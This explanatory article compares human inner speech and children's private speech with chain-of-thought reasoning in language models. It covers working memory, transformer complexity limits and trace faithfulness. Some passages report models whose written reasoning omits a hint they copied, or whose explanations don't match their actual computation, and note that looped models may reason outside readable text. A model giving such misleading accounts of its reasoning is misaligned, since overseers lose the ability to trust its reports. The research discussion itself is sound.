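# Inner speech in human deliberation and chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

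## What inner speech and chain-of-thought are

Inner speech is the experience of silently talking to oneself. Many people notice it when they plan a day, rehearse a telephone number or tell themselves to keep quiet. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Chain-of-thought (CoT) is the practice of having a language model write intermediate steps before its answer. The text of those steps is called a reasoning trace.

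A person adding 47 and 38 in their head may silently say, "Seven and eight is fifteen, carry the one; four and three is seven, and one is eight; eighty-five." A model that has to show its steps may write that 7 + 8 = 15, that the 5 stays and the 1 carries, that 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and that the answer is 85. The words are nearly the same, but it is harder to tell whether they play the same role in reaching the answer. The person may have reached 85 before finishing the sentence, and a model can produce 85 without writing any steps. In either case, the words might carry out the calculation, help with it, or accompany a result reached some other way.

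### Inner speech and its relatives

In their review of the psychological research, *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) define inner speech as "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible articulation". They call their own definition simplistic because the experiences vary so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) ties inner speech to natural languages, such as English or American Sign Language, rather than an innate mental code. It adds that each person can know about their own inner speech in a way nobody else can. This privacy is the main obstacle to studying inner speech.

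Expanded inner speech keeps the sound of spoken language and the turn-taking of conversation. Condensed inner speech consists of fragments that a listener would not understand. For example, the word "interview" can stand for an appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare. In Fernyhough's model, the condensed form is the default, and people expand it under stress or when a task gets hard. Researchers who look only for full silent sentences could therefore miss much of a person's inner speech. Inner speech can also be either a monologue or a dialogue in which people ask themselves questions and answer them.

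Private speech is audible speech addressed to oneself. Nearly all young children use it while doing a task, and some adults still do. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that it turns into inner speech as the child grows.

Inner speech also appears in research on working memory, the holding of information during a task. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's influential model, a part of working memory called the phonological loop handles verbal material. The loop has a passive store, in which a sound fades within one or two seconds, and a rehearsal process that refreshes the sound by silently repeating it. Rehearsal is inner speech or something very close to it, though inner speech includes much more than rehearsal.

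Some of the evidence for the loop comes from errors. People confuse words that sound alike, and they remember fewer words when the words take longer to say. Other evidence comes from interference. In articulatory suppression, a person repeats a simple word or syllable aloud, which makes inner speech hard to produce and impairs memory for verbal material. Tapping out spatial patterns instead impairs visual and spatial memory. When a person adds 47 + 38, the loop would hold the carried 1 in memory while they add the tens.

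### How written steps become input

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out the standard design. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). At the top it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

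Pr(xᵢ | x₀, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run of the network is called a forward pass.

Suppose the model has written "7 + 8 =". The next pass produces "15", which then becomes part of the input, just as the question is. A later pass can read the carried 1 from the text instead of recomputing it. Later passes can also use internal activity from earlier positions, but that information moves only upward through the layers. In the standard design, a result that first appears at the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. The written "15" serves much the same purpose as the rehearsed "fifteen" in the phonological loop, except that it does not fade after two seconds.

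### From prompts to reasoning models

Users were prompting GPT-3 to produce an "internal monologue" in 2020, and a paper on "scratchpads" for intermediate computation appeared in 2021. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists both. The practice got its name and first systematic tests in 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question, with the reasoning written out before each answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM rose from 17.9% correct with ordinary examples to 56.9% with worked ones. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or more improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with ordinary examples. On single-step problems, the gain was tiny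 or negative.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then gave it the question and its reasoning with a second prompt asking for the answer. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On two sets of commonsense questions, adding the sentence did not improve accuracy, and on one of them accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

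Prompting draws on whatever ability a model already has. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, to write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1 popularized the idea in 2024, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made a recipe public. In its simplest version, R1-Zero, the model receives a problem with a checkable answer and produces 16 attempts, each with its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them. A program rewards a correct answer and the proper format. It then compares each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with those of the group:

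Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive Aᵢ and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative Aᵢ. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

The reward in this scheme is not based on the content of the reasoning, so training favors any text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the text describes how the model reaches that answer. By late 2026, such models are common. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes them as a standard part of new releases, which now often let the user choose how much the model reasons.

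### Answers learned in advance

An adult who knows that 7 + 8 is 15 recalls the answer through an association learned by counting in childhood. This is an example of amortized computation, in which work done earlier during learning allows a fast learned mapping to produce an answer without fresh step-by-step reasoning. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads one large cost over many years of use.

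Language models do much of their computation without writing it out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal activity of the company's model Claude as it adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One pathway computes the approximate size of the sum while another determines its last digit, and together they give 95. Claude learned this method during training, without anyone programming it.

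Fresh deliberation means working through steps for the problem at hand. Xiao and Zhu compare answering at once to psychology's "System 1" (fast intuition) and working in steps to "System 2" (slow reasoning). In their invented example, John is twice Mary's age, and Mary will be 10 in three years. A model that answers at once might combine "twice" and "10" and give John's age as 20, while one that first writes that Mary is now 7 gets 14.

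Whether a model writes out its steps doesn't determine whether its reasoning is fresh or amortized. Anthropic also found that Claude can make a short chain of inferences without writing it out. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activity representing Texas appeared inside the network and led to the answer Austin. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the answer became Sacramento. A model can also write out, step by step, a solution it memorized in training. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models which predict ordinary text better after their first stage of training also reason better without a written trace. As models improve, they may therefore no longer need to write out some steps that earlier models needed.

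### Three roles for the words

Words have a carrying role when they perform the computation, so that computation would not happen without them. They have a supporting role when they help a nonverbal process by holding an item in memory, cueing a fact or steering attention. They have an accompanying role when they occur alongside a process that reaches the result without them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly sorts philosophers' views of inner speech by whether they treat it as a kind of thought, an aid to thought or an expression of thought, and notes that one person can hold more than one of these views. The last category only loosely matches the role of accompanying thought, because José Luis Bermúdez holds that inner speech expresses thoughts but also that producing the sentence can help to form the thought.

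The hardest distinction to draw is between inner speech that supports reasoning and inner speech that is part of it. The philosopher Wade Munroe considers someone doing mental arithmetic who silently repeats "six" because the number will be needed later. In Baddeley's model of working memory, the phonological loop stores only the sound, so the person must interpret it as the number six before going on. Munroe concludes that the inner speech is an essential part of the reasoning. His argument depends on Baddeley's model, and a person could presumably picture the digit instead. Still, describing this use of inner speech as "only memory" may dismiss its role in reasoning too quickly.

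Three kinds of result bear on which role the words have in a given task.

| Role | Performance when the words are blocked | Internal activity before the words | Known causes missing from the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Collapses on tasks that need the steps | No settled answer until the steps are out | Few; the steps contain what decided the answer |
| Supporting | Drops, most of all when memory or attention is stretched | Partial results, which the words sharpen or change | Some |
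| Accompanying | Hardly changes | The answer is there early and the words leave it alone | Many, often with a plausible substitute |

The most direct way to test whether reasoning depends on words is to block them. Articulatory suppression does this in people, but any second task takes attention, so careful experimenters compare it with a wordless one, such as tapping. For models, the measure is no-CoT performance, which is how well a model does when it must answer without writing reasoning first. Wei and colleagues also ran controls. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy stayed about where it was without any reasoning, and the same happened when the reasoning came after the answer. In those models, then, the gain depended on what the steps contained and on their coming first. A null result is harder to interpret. If performance holds up without words, there is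 another way to reach the answer, but the person or model may still have used words when they were available.

For the second test, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads information such as the coming answer from a network's internal activity. If a probe finds 85 before the model has written "7 + 8", this suggests that the steps accompany the answer without producing it. The result is not conclusive, because a network can contain information that it never uses, and later steps can change an early tentative answer. Changing the activity and checking whether the answer changes, as in the swap of Texas for California, provides stronger evidence.

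An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what actually produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful trace: its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, they leave out no critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. In their hypothetical example, a model is finding the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and a hint in the prompt falsely gives the total as 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. Such an omission makes the account incomplete, but some of the written steps may still have affected the answer. Barez and colleagues class a trace that merely leaves out a memorized shortcut as "lossy, not false".

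They also cite Claude's addition. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one and did not mention the two pathways. But it gave this description after the answer, so the description could not have helped produce the answer. The example is evidence about how well a model explains an answer afterwards, not about what a trace written before the answer does.

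### Two differences at the outset

The brain's neurons feed back on one another continuously, so a person can fall silent halfway through a sentence and keep thinking. A standard language model goes through its layers once per pass and computes nothing between passes. This contrast is less clear than it was a year ago. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes press accounts that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) relays a report that Astra is a looped transformer. In that design, activity goes through the same layers several times before the model produces a token, which gives it some room to work without words.

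The other difference is that a trace is text that others can read. Researchers can save it, count its words, delete a step or insert a false one. To study inner speech, they have to rely on what people report or infer it from what goes wrong when they interfere with it. In this respect a trace is closer to private speech, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens it to an inner monologue because many products hide the trace from the user. Even then, the developer can read the trace, which no one can do with another person's inner speech.

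A readable trace is not necessarily humanlike either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 on sentences that people find hard to process, and its traces were longer for these than for plain sentences, much as one would expect of a human reader. But R1 also commonly produced about 1,000 tokens of reasoning for the plain sentences, and about 3,000 for some.

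## Theoretical arguments about what words add to thinking

People disagreed about the role of words in thought long before anyone could test their views. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates defines thinking as the soul's conversation with itself. John Locke held that people adopted language to communicate their thoughts. Philosophers still argue over whether thoughts consist of words. For language models, computer scientists have proved theorems about the narrower question of how much a network can compute before it has to output text.

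### The dispute over thinking in language

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in an innate mental code, often called Mentalese, which has its own grammar and meanings. A child learning the word "dog" has to guess its meaning, and Fodor held that the child must already have some medium in which to guess. Animals also solve problems without any public language. If Fodor is right, a silent English sentence can at most express a thought that already exists in Mentalese. The psychologist Willem Levelt's model of speaking fits this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speaker in Levelt's model starts with a "message" that has conceptual structure but no words, and later stages put it into language.

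Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) defend a related view in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*. They argue partly from brain imaging and from people who still reason well after losing language, and partly from how languages are built. For example, frequent words tend to be short, which makes speech efficient. The argument from how languages are built seems weaker, because a tool that evolved for communication may still be useful for thinking. Vicente and Martínez Manrique (2011), in *Inner Speech: Nature and Functions*, note that Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff believe both that language evolved for communication and that it is useful for thinking.

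By contrast, Peter Carruthers argued in 1996 that some conscious thoughts are literally sentences of a natural language, because they appear that way in introspection. He later argued that inner speech expresses a judgment and broadcasts information between parts of the mind that otherwise communicate poorly. We can't tell by introspection which view is right, because a person who notices the silent sentence "I should leave" can't tell from the experience whether the sentence was the decision or followed it.

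Andy Clark's argument relies less on introspection. He argues that once a person has put a thought into words, they can keep it in mind and ask whether it is true or what follows from it. Clark calls this "second-order dynamics". José Luis Bermúdez went further and argued that words are necessary for this. In his view, a person can evaluate a thought only if it is in a form that has the structure of a proposition and is open to introspection. Mentalese has the structure, but nobody can introspect it, so only natural language meets both requirements. His assumption that people can evaluate a thought only by inspecting the form it takes is doubtful. A chess player who pictures a move and sees that it loses the queen seems to have evaluated a plan without putting it into words.

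The philosopher Keith Frankish describes how silent sentences might help someone make a decision. Someone wonders whether to go to a party and silently asks, "Do I want to go?" Hearing the question prompts a prediction that Henry will be there. Putting that into words prompts the question of whether they want to meet Henry, and then the thought that Henry will want to discuss the budget cuts. They decide to stay at home. Each sentence gives the nonverbal parts of the mind new input, much as each token a language model writes becomes input for its next forward pass.

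Some philosophers who follow Vygotsky hold that part of thinking is itself inner speech. To speak, a person selects a concept that has a word, then selects the word with its grammar, and then works out its sound. These philosophers count any mental episode that gets as far as selecting the word as inner speech, even if no sound comes to mind. Since they also hold that only the speech system gives thoughts this kind of meaning and grammar, they conclude that every thought that has them is inner speech. This conclusion depends heavily on their definition, which includes episodes that nobody experiences as words and so covers more than the inner speech people report. Fodor would also deny that only the speech system can supply meaning and grammar. And if no complete thought comes before a silent sentence, something else has to start the sentence, and nobody has yet explained in detail what that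 is.

Wade Munroe's argument about the silently repeated "six" avoids most of these problems. If the person has to work out the number from a remembered sound, then having said "six" is part of their grounds for the answer. Munroe concludes that people reason from facts about the words they use as well as from what the words mean. A shopper who relies on a list does something similar, since the list is their evidence of what they decided to buy. The argument gives inner speech a role in some reasoning without implying that all thought takes place in inner speech.

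Putting things into words can also make them harder to recognize later. Vicente and Martínez Manrique describe experiments in which people watched a video of a person and then either described that person or read an unrelated text. Those who gave a description were worse at picking the person out later. This would be surprising if people already remembered faces in words.

The two sides are partly compatible, because language can be mainly for communication and still help people to plan or to check an argument, as Clark thinks. They still disagree about whether any kind of thinking is impossible without words, and theoretical arguments have not settled that. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner notes that early language models such as GPT-3 wrote fluently without lasting memories, stable goals or anything like a visual imagination, which suggests to him that language is separate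 from these abilities. He proposes using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system. The weaknesses he lists fit GPT-3 better than current models, as he partly acknowledges.

### Why a fixed number of layers limits the steps

The argument for written steps in language models is more exact, because researchers know how information can move through the network. Suppose that five colored cups stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time. A model can write the whole row after each swap:

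| Move | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green | white | yellow |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | green | blue | red | white | yellow |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | green | yellow | red | white | blue |
| Swap places 3 and 4 | green | yellow | white | red | blue |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | yellow | green | white | red | blue |
| Swap places 4 and 5 | yellow | green | white | blue | red |

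To write each new row, the model only has to copy the previous row and swap two colors, which is as easy after 5,000 swaps as after five. The number of forward passes grows with the list, so the model always has enough.

A model that has to answer immediately must combine all the swaps in one pass. A longer list gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. The model could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of taking the swaps one at a time. This takes about ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million, so a long enough list still needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can perform.

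Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made this limit precise for transformers, the standard design for language models. They proved that circuits in the class TC⁰ can do anything one forward pass can, provided that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives the standard definitions of TC⁰ and another class, NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are on. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length.

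In 1989 David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no fixed transformer can track five cups in one pass for lists of every length. This limit doesn't apply to four cups, because there is a constant-depth shortcut for tracking them.

A transformer can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that if the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input, a transformer can do anything a machine with a fixed set of states can do, including tracking the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that to evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations directly, a transformer of fixed depth needs a size that grows faster than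 any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve the same problems if it writes out the derivation. Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of constant depth can use T written steps to compute whatever a circuit with T gates can, in effect by writing down the output of each gate.

Proofs of this kind typically make the transformer imitate a simple computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the written tokens record the computer's state and the contents of its memory. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), letting a transformer write even slightly more steps strictly enlarges the set of problems it can solve.

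### The assumption behind the proofs

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they are the same, a network of constant depth could track the cups after all. AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but papers from that November still treat this one as open. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, calls the difference a "standard conjecture". *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes even a much weaker result as a major open problem, namely a superpolynomial lower bound for threshold circuits of depth two. A proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would imply this bound, since depth two is a special case of constant depth.

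Later that month, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹. That could change quickly. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". Most experts expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, and a proof that they do would make the theorems about transformers unconditional.

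Some limits hold without that assumption. If a network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, one pass falls within AC⁰, a smaller class without threshold gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) also credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with proving the first unconditional limits for multi-layer transformers of the kind language models use.

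### Where real models fail

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on problems like the cups, with lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote the running result after every item solved lists of every length, while models that answered directly did well only on short lists. Adding layers to the models that answered directly let them handle longer lists, as the depth argument predicts. When the researchers trained models to write a set number of steps, only those that wrote one step per item solved the task.

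Large commercial models fail on problems too short for the depth argument to explain. Lee gave a model with 27 billion parameters a list of just two rearrangements to combine. Without visible reasoning, it answered 3 of 100 correctly and usually repeated the latest rearrangement as if it were the result. With written steps, it answered 96 of 100 correctly. Combining two rearrangements takes one operation, and a model of that size almost certainly has enough layers for it, so the model probably never learned to do this without writing. Lee also warns that a limit on arbitrarily long inputs doesn't explain errors on short ones.

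Lee then tested ten models on documents in which five people swapped rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents by reasoning in writing, while four other models solved none. Sonnet typically wrote 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at each length. This is close to the theorems' requirement that reasoning grow steadily with input length.

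The steps don't have to be in words, however. In another condition, the models only listed which two people swapped rooms on each line, and a simple program outside the model applied the swaps in order, storing each arrangement as a whole number. The seven models that Lee tested this way at every length all solved every document, though none had been asked to reason in writing. The task needs somewhere to keep an intermediate result and a way to use it in the next step, and text is one way to provide both.

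### Steps that connect separate experiences

Written steps may also help when a network has plenty of layers but has never seen the relevant facts together. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) make this case in *Why Think Step by Step?*. Suppose that storms raise the river and a high river stops the ferry. A model has read about storms together with the river, and about the river together with the ferry, but never about storms together with the ferry. It knows that the river is high on 90% of stormy days, and that the ferry stops on 80% of days with a high river and 10% of other days. If the storm affects the ferry only through the river, then:

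P(ferry stops | storm) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that predicts directly from the storm whether the ferry will stop has no examples of the two together to learn from, and may fall back on how often the ferry stops in general. If one day in five is stormy and the river is high on a tenth of the calm days, the ferry stops on about 28% of all days. A model that first writes down whether the river is high can use two relationships it has learned well, between storms and the river and between the river and the ferry. Averaged over many attempts, its answers put the chance that the ferry stops in a storm at 73%.

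Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a chain, where the training data show only neighboring variables together. Going through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate than predicting directly. They then trained small language models on samples from artificial networks of linked variables. Each sample gave the values of only some variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. They asked the models for the probability of one member of such a pair given the other. The models either answered directly or first produced values for intermediate variables, which they chose themselves in one condition.

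Intermediate steps helped only when the training samples grouped variables that directly influence one another. Training on these local groups and then reasoning through the steps also took much less data than training on all the variables at once. This may help explain why Wei and colleagues found so little benefit on single-step problems, where a model has probably already seen the question and the answer close together.

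### Whether the arguments apply to people

The depth argument doesn't show that people need words, because feedback in the brain lets the same tissue work on a problem repeatedly. *The Lagrangian Brain* describes running time as the depth of the computation in circuits that run until they settle. A person watching the cups can update a mental picture after each swap without naming a color. They might still say "red is in four" to themselves to keep track, but then the words only help with memory.

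The argument about separate experiences applies better to people, because it doesn't depend on how many layers a network has. People also learn about the world in pieces, and many of their conclusions connect things they have never seen together. But the argument shows only that the intermediate step is useful, not that it has to be put into words. Someone could picture the high river instead of naming it, and Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin inside the network, without writing "Texas".

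Networks that loop their layers weaken the depth argument for models as well. A network that runs the same layers a fixed eight times is just a deeper network, and a long enough list will still need more steps than it has. He and colleagues apply their limit to models that reason in internal activity instead of text, as long as the number of passes stays constant. The limit no longer holds if the number of loops can grow with the input. A thousand swaps can be combined in pairs in about ten rounds, so a modest number of loops could in principle replace the tens of thousands of tokens that Sonnet wrote. If OpenAI's Astra uses looped layers, as press accounts report, the theorems give less reason to expect its hard reasoning to appear in its text. The theorems don't show that training would teach a network to use its loops this way.

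### What a particular trace does

Theory shows what a trace could do for a model and, on some tasks, what it must do. He and colleagues call the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on a task its "ceiling". They proved that if a model scores above the ceiling, replacing its trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler tokens, brings the score down to the ceiling or below. They also proved that no constant-depth computation could have written the successful traces, even approximately. Such a trace therefore can't just express a result that the model had fully worked out in its first pass. The words are part of the computation, although the proof doesn't require that anyone be able to read them, and they could be in a private code.

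Most questions that people ask a model haven't been proven to require written steps. A model can answer 7 + 8 in one pass, and no theorem prevents it from writing a page of steps that don't affect the answer. Even for hard problems, the theorems don't identify which sentences of a trace mattered. He and colleagues erased the traces of open reasoning models on AIME and MATH-500, two sets of mathematics problems also not known to require written steps, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole trace. When they kept only the first part of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Some of the drop may therefore come from models copying a finished answer out of the trace, and a model that does this will fail without its trace no matter how it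 first arrived at the answer.

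## How children's private speech becomes inner speech

A four-year-old building a tower often says aloud what an adult would say silently. Psychologists have studied this private speech for about a century, partly to learn what inner speech does. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky disagreed about whether the words help the child.

### Piaget and Vygotsky

Piaget recorded children's talk and sorted it into two kinds. In socialized speech, children ask, threaten or inform, and want a response. In egocentric speech, they talk about what they are doing without trying to communicate, and often don't care whether anyone listens. He called this speech egocentric because he thought young children don't yet separate their own point of view from other people's. Among children in their seventh year, 44 to 47% of talk was egocentric, and Piaget thought the share was much higher in younger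 children. He believed that this talk accompanies an activity without changing it, and that it fades at about seven or eight, when children begin to want to work together.

Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking*, put the stages in a different order, with social speech first. Adults and children use speech to direct one another, and children then begin to direct themselves in the same way, first aloud and later silently. Private speech "goes underground" rather than dying out. Vygotsky thought the words came to support the child's thinking or even to carry it, whereas Piaget thought they only accompanied it.

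To test this, Vygotsky and his colleagues arranged activities much like Piaget's but added obstacles. A child about to draw would find no paper, or no pencil of the right color. Private speech almost doubled. One child wondered aloud where the blue pencil was, then decided to use the red one and wet the drawing so that it would darken and look blue. Without obstacles, the children talked to themselves slightly less than Piaget's had.

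Vygotsky also describes a boy of five and a half whose pencil broke while he was drawing a streetcar. The boy muttered, "It's broken," switched to watercolors and painted a streetcar damaged in an accident. Vygotsky thought the remark had clearly changed the drawing. It may have, but the sight of the broken pencil alone could have given the boy the idea. Vygotsky's observation about timing is more informative. Younger children's remarks tended to mark the end of an action or a turning point in it. As children grew older, the remarks moved to the middle of the action and then to the beginning, where they could serve as a plan.

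### Taking away the listener

Vygotsky reasoned that if private speech comes from a failure to adapt to other people, children should produce more of it when there is nobody to adapt to. If it is instead social speech that hasn't yet fully separated from talk with others, they should produce less. In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky (1934) reports three sets of tests, each of which compared children with their own earlier behavior in ordinary company.

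| What Vygotsky removed | How | Change in private speech |
|---|---|---|
| The belief that others understand | The child played among deaf children or children who spoke another language | Fell to nothing in most children, and about eightfold in the rest |
| Familiar company | The child was among strangers, at a table in a corner, or alone | Fell about sixfold |
| The chance to be heard | The child sat far from others in a large hall, competed with an orchestra or other loud noise, or had to whisper | Fell about 5.4-fold |

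Vygotsky called this a decisive experiment, but he doesn't say how many children took part. The last set is the weakest evidence, because any theory would predict that a child told to whisper will talk aloud less. The first is harder to explain otherwise, although children may simply be shy around unfamiliar companions.

Alexander Luria, Vygotsky's colleague, presented the work on obstacles at a congress in New Haven in 1929. Piaget gave a talk there the same morning, according to *Alexander Luria and Jean Piaget* (Ratcliff and van der Veer, 2025). Piaget and Vygotsky never met, and Vygotsky died in 1934. In *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks* (1962), Piaget replied that he was "in complete agreement" with the hypothesis that private speech develops into inner speech. He also conceded that the amount of private speech varies too much with the situation to serve as a measure of how egocentric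 a child is.

Piaget didn't give up the idea of egocentrism. He compared the child to a new lecturer whose students can't follow him because he considers only his own point of view, even though he means his words for them and believes they understand. Piaget said he had always thought of children this way. On that view, he too could expect children to stop talking once they realized that nobody understood them, so the listener tests don't separate the two theories as clearly as Vygotsky believed.

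Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a later experiment that supports part of Vygotsky's account. Three- and four-year-olds did an unfamiliar sorting task with or without another person in the room. They commented aloud more when someone was there, but their mumbled and incomplete remarks didn't change significantly. The clear commentary may have been partly for the other person, while the mumbling was closer to speech for oneself.

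### The rise and fall with age

Private speech usually appears at two or three, when children begin to talk in earnest, and is common from three to eight. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough say it peaks at around five, while Geva and Fernyhough (2019), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, say it peaks between four and seven. Early private speech often has nothing to do with what the child is doing. Later, children describe their actions or tell themselves what to do next, and later still they whisper, mutter or move their lips silently.

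Much of this evidence relies on a three-level scheme for classifying private speech that the psychologist Laura Berk published in 1986. Level 1 is talk unrelated to the task, such as wordplay. Level 2 is audible talk about the task, and level 3 covers the muttering and lip movements that suggest inner speech. *Private Speech on an Executive Task* (Fernyhough and Fradley, 2005) reports that Berk and her colleagues found high levels of private speech well into the elementary school years, and that other researchers have found it in adults. These findings complicate Vygotsky's account, in which private speech drops to nothing by school age.

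### Middling difficulty

Vygotsky's experiments with obstacles suggest that children talk to themselves more as a task gets harder, and several studies have found this. But if the talk is a tool, it should help little with a task that a child can already do silently or one that is hopelessly hard, so children should talk most on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

In 1989 Behrend, Rosengren and Perlmutter watched two- to five-year-olds solve puzzles, either alone or with a parent. Private speech peaked on puzzles that matched a child's ability or went slightly beyond it. Because the puzzles differed in kind as well as in difficulty, the researchers couldn't test this pattern statistically.

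Fernyhough and Fradley got around this with the Tower of London, a planning puzzle in which a child moves three colored balls, one at a time, between three pegs of different heights to match a model. The puzzle looks much the same at every level, but the minimum number of moves can vary. In each of two sessions a week apart, 46 five- and six-year-olds from two English schools tried puzzles that needed two, three, four and five moves. An experimenter sat nearby, since company encourages private speech, and told the children they could talk aloud if they liked.

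A coder who didn't know the hypotheses then sorted the children's remarks from video. A remark counted as social if, for example, the child looked at the experimenter within two seconds of it, or if it continued the topic of the experimenter's last remark. All other remarks counted as private. This rule matters because a child who says "Where's the pencil?" near an adult may be asking for help.

The relation between private speech and difficulty was curved, as the researchers had predicted. They had also expected the share of remarks about the task to rise as the puzzles got harder, but it didn't. The curve fits Vygotsky's theory but doesn't establish it, because the children always did the puzzles from easiest to hardest. Practice and tiredness therefore increased along with difficulty, and either could have affected how much the children talked.

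### Private speech and success

In the same study, children who produced more task-related private speech did better on the puzzles they were working on at the time, but their private speech didn't predict how well they did later. Several earlier studies had instead linked private speech to failure at the time and success later, as one would expect if children talk to themselves most while they are still learning. Other studies, including Berk's 1986 study, found little or no relation.

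In 1997, Adam Winsler and colleagues found that after an adult had given preschoolers some guidance on a task, the children were more likely to succeed if they talked to themselves than if they stayed silent. They had to work out whether two pictures shared a shape or a color, and then choose the card that stood for the shared feature.

Task difficulty makes such results hard to interpret. If talking helps every child a little but hard puzzles prompt the most talk, talk will correlate with failure across all the puzzles, even though each child would have done worse in silence. Talk can also correlate with success without causing it. A child who has just seen the solution may announce it, and a child who is good with words may also be good at puzzles. Fernyhough and Fradley tested the children's vocabulary to control for verbal ability, but no study can measure everything that might make a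 child both talkative and successful. Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010), in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning in Middle Childhood*, conclude that such correlations can't show whether private speech is useful or "merely happens to accompany" success.

Telling some people to talk aloud and others to keep quiet may not show whether private speech helps. *Private Speech Amount Predicts Memory Performance* (2023) points out that those who keep quiet may switch to inner speech. If inner speech works equally well, the two groups will perform alike, and private speech will wrongly appear useless.

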